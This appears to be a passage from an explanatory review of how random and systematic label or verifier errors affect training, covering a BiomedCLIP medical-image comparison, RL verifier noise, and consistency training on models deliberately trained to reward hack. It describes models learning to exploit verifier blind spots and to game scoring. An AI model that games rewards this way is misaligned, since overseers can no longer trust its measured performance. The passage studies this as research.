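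The most direct recent comparison uses medical images. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical pictures and captions, to label three image collections. They then trained smaller networks on a few expert labels plus either BiomedCLIP's labels or correct labels randomly flipped to match BiomedCLIP's error rate. The table shows the AUC with 100 expert labels.

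| Images | Wrong labels | Expert labels only | With BiomedCLIP's labels | With randomly flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue | 27.2% | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions | 20.5% | 0.656 | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Chest X-rays | 28.3% | 0.539 | 0.619 | 0.575 |

For tissue and skin images, a team that tested the plan with random label flips would decide to add the automatic labels, but BiomedCLIP's actual labels would make its classifier worse. On the tissue images, networks trained mostly on BiomedCLIP's labels stayed close to BiomedCLIP's own AUC of 0.84, as if they had inherited nearly all its systematic errors. The skin result is harder to interpret because BiomedCLIP's labels lacked necessary detail as well as containing errors. BiomedCLIP only separated malignant from benign lesions, while the networks had to distinguish eight diagnoses.

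The X-ray result is the opposite because most of the conditions are rare. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition, flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 14 true positives and 277 false ones. BiomedCLIP only judged whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but that is useful evidence for many conditions. Random flips therefore aren't always the milder kind of noise, even at the same rate.

### Faulty rewards

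Errors can also enter through the automatic checker, or verifier, that rewards a language model for correct answers during reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if it has nothing to do with the question or answer beyond whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on a property such as format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Random errors weaken the training signal by a factor of

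J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

With error rates of 10% and 20%, 70% of the signal remains and still favours correct answers. A verifier that accepts any answer containing a certain phrase rewards the phrase, whether or not the answer is correct.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares the effects of random and systematic verifier errors on two language models. Training slowed but led to similar final performance when the verifier made random errors or systematically rejected correct answers in English. When the verifier accepted wrong answers with a particular feature, performance levelled off or collapsed, depending on the feature. Whether a systematic error rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones can therefore matter as much as whether the error is systematic.

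Some tests of verifier noise leave out the danger that a model will learn to exploit the verifier's errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupts the results of code tests in four patterns, some of which affect several tests or answers at once. The noise changes each time the model is given the same problem, so the model has no consistent error to learn. The paper acknowledges that these controlled patterns don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots, and it also uses a language model as a more realistic verifier.

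### Replacing labels from one model with another's

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) examines consistency training, in which a language model learns from its own answers, for instance by generating several and training on the one it gives the highest probability. Africa and Mani applied this to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, varying both the source of the labels and the share they replaced. They caution that such models may be poor proxies for ones that go wrong naturally. Much the same doubt applies to classifiers trained on noisy labels.

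The label-source test used a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to reward hack, that is, to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The model did this in 22.8% of tests. Africa and Mani replaced some of the training answers it had generated with answers from another 8B model or from the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table shows how much consistency training then changed its reward-hacking rate, averaged over five ways of generating the labels.

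| Source of the replacement labels | None replaced | A quarter replaced | Half replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other 8B model | −19.5% | −27.8% | −39.0% |
| 70B model | −24.9% | −11.7% | −2.4% |

These must be relative changes, since a rate of 22.8% can't fall by 39 percentage points. On that reading, replacing half the labels with the 8B model's reduced reward hacking to about 14%, while using the 70B model's left it at about 22%. The two figures for no replacement should be equal apart from chance, because the training labels came from the same process. They differ by 5.4 points, much less than the 36.6-point gap between the sources when half the labels were replaced.

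The source of the replacement labels mattered more than the share replaced, because the source determined whether replacing labels helped or hurt, while the share determined the size of the effect. The stronger model's labels did worse, so a source's general ability did not predict the value of its labels. Africa and Mani suggest that labels from a weaker model may be preferable when label quality is uncertain, but evidence from one model and one kind of misbehaviour is too little to support a general rule.

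The test also doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels, because the labels are whole answers and Africa and Mani didn't count how many of the replacements were bad. They describe the 8B source as the instruction-tuned model in one place and the base model in another, which makes the result harder to explain. They suggest, among other explanations, that the 70B model's answers differ too much from what the smaller model would write. Using answers from an unrelated model of about the same size would help separate the effect of unfamiliar answers from that of a stronger source.
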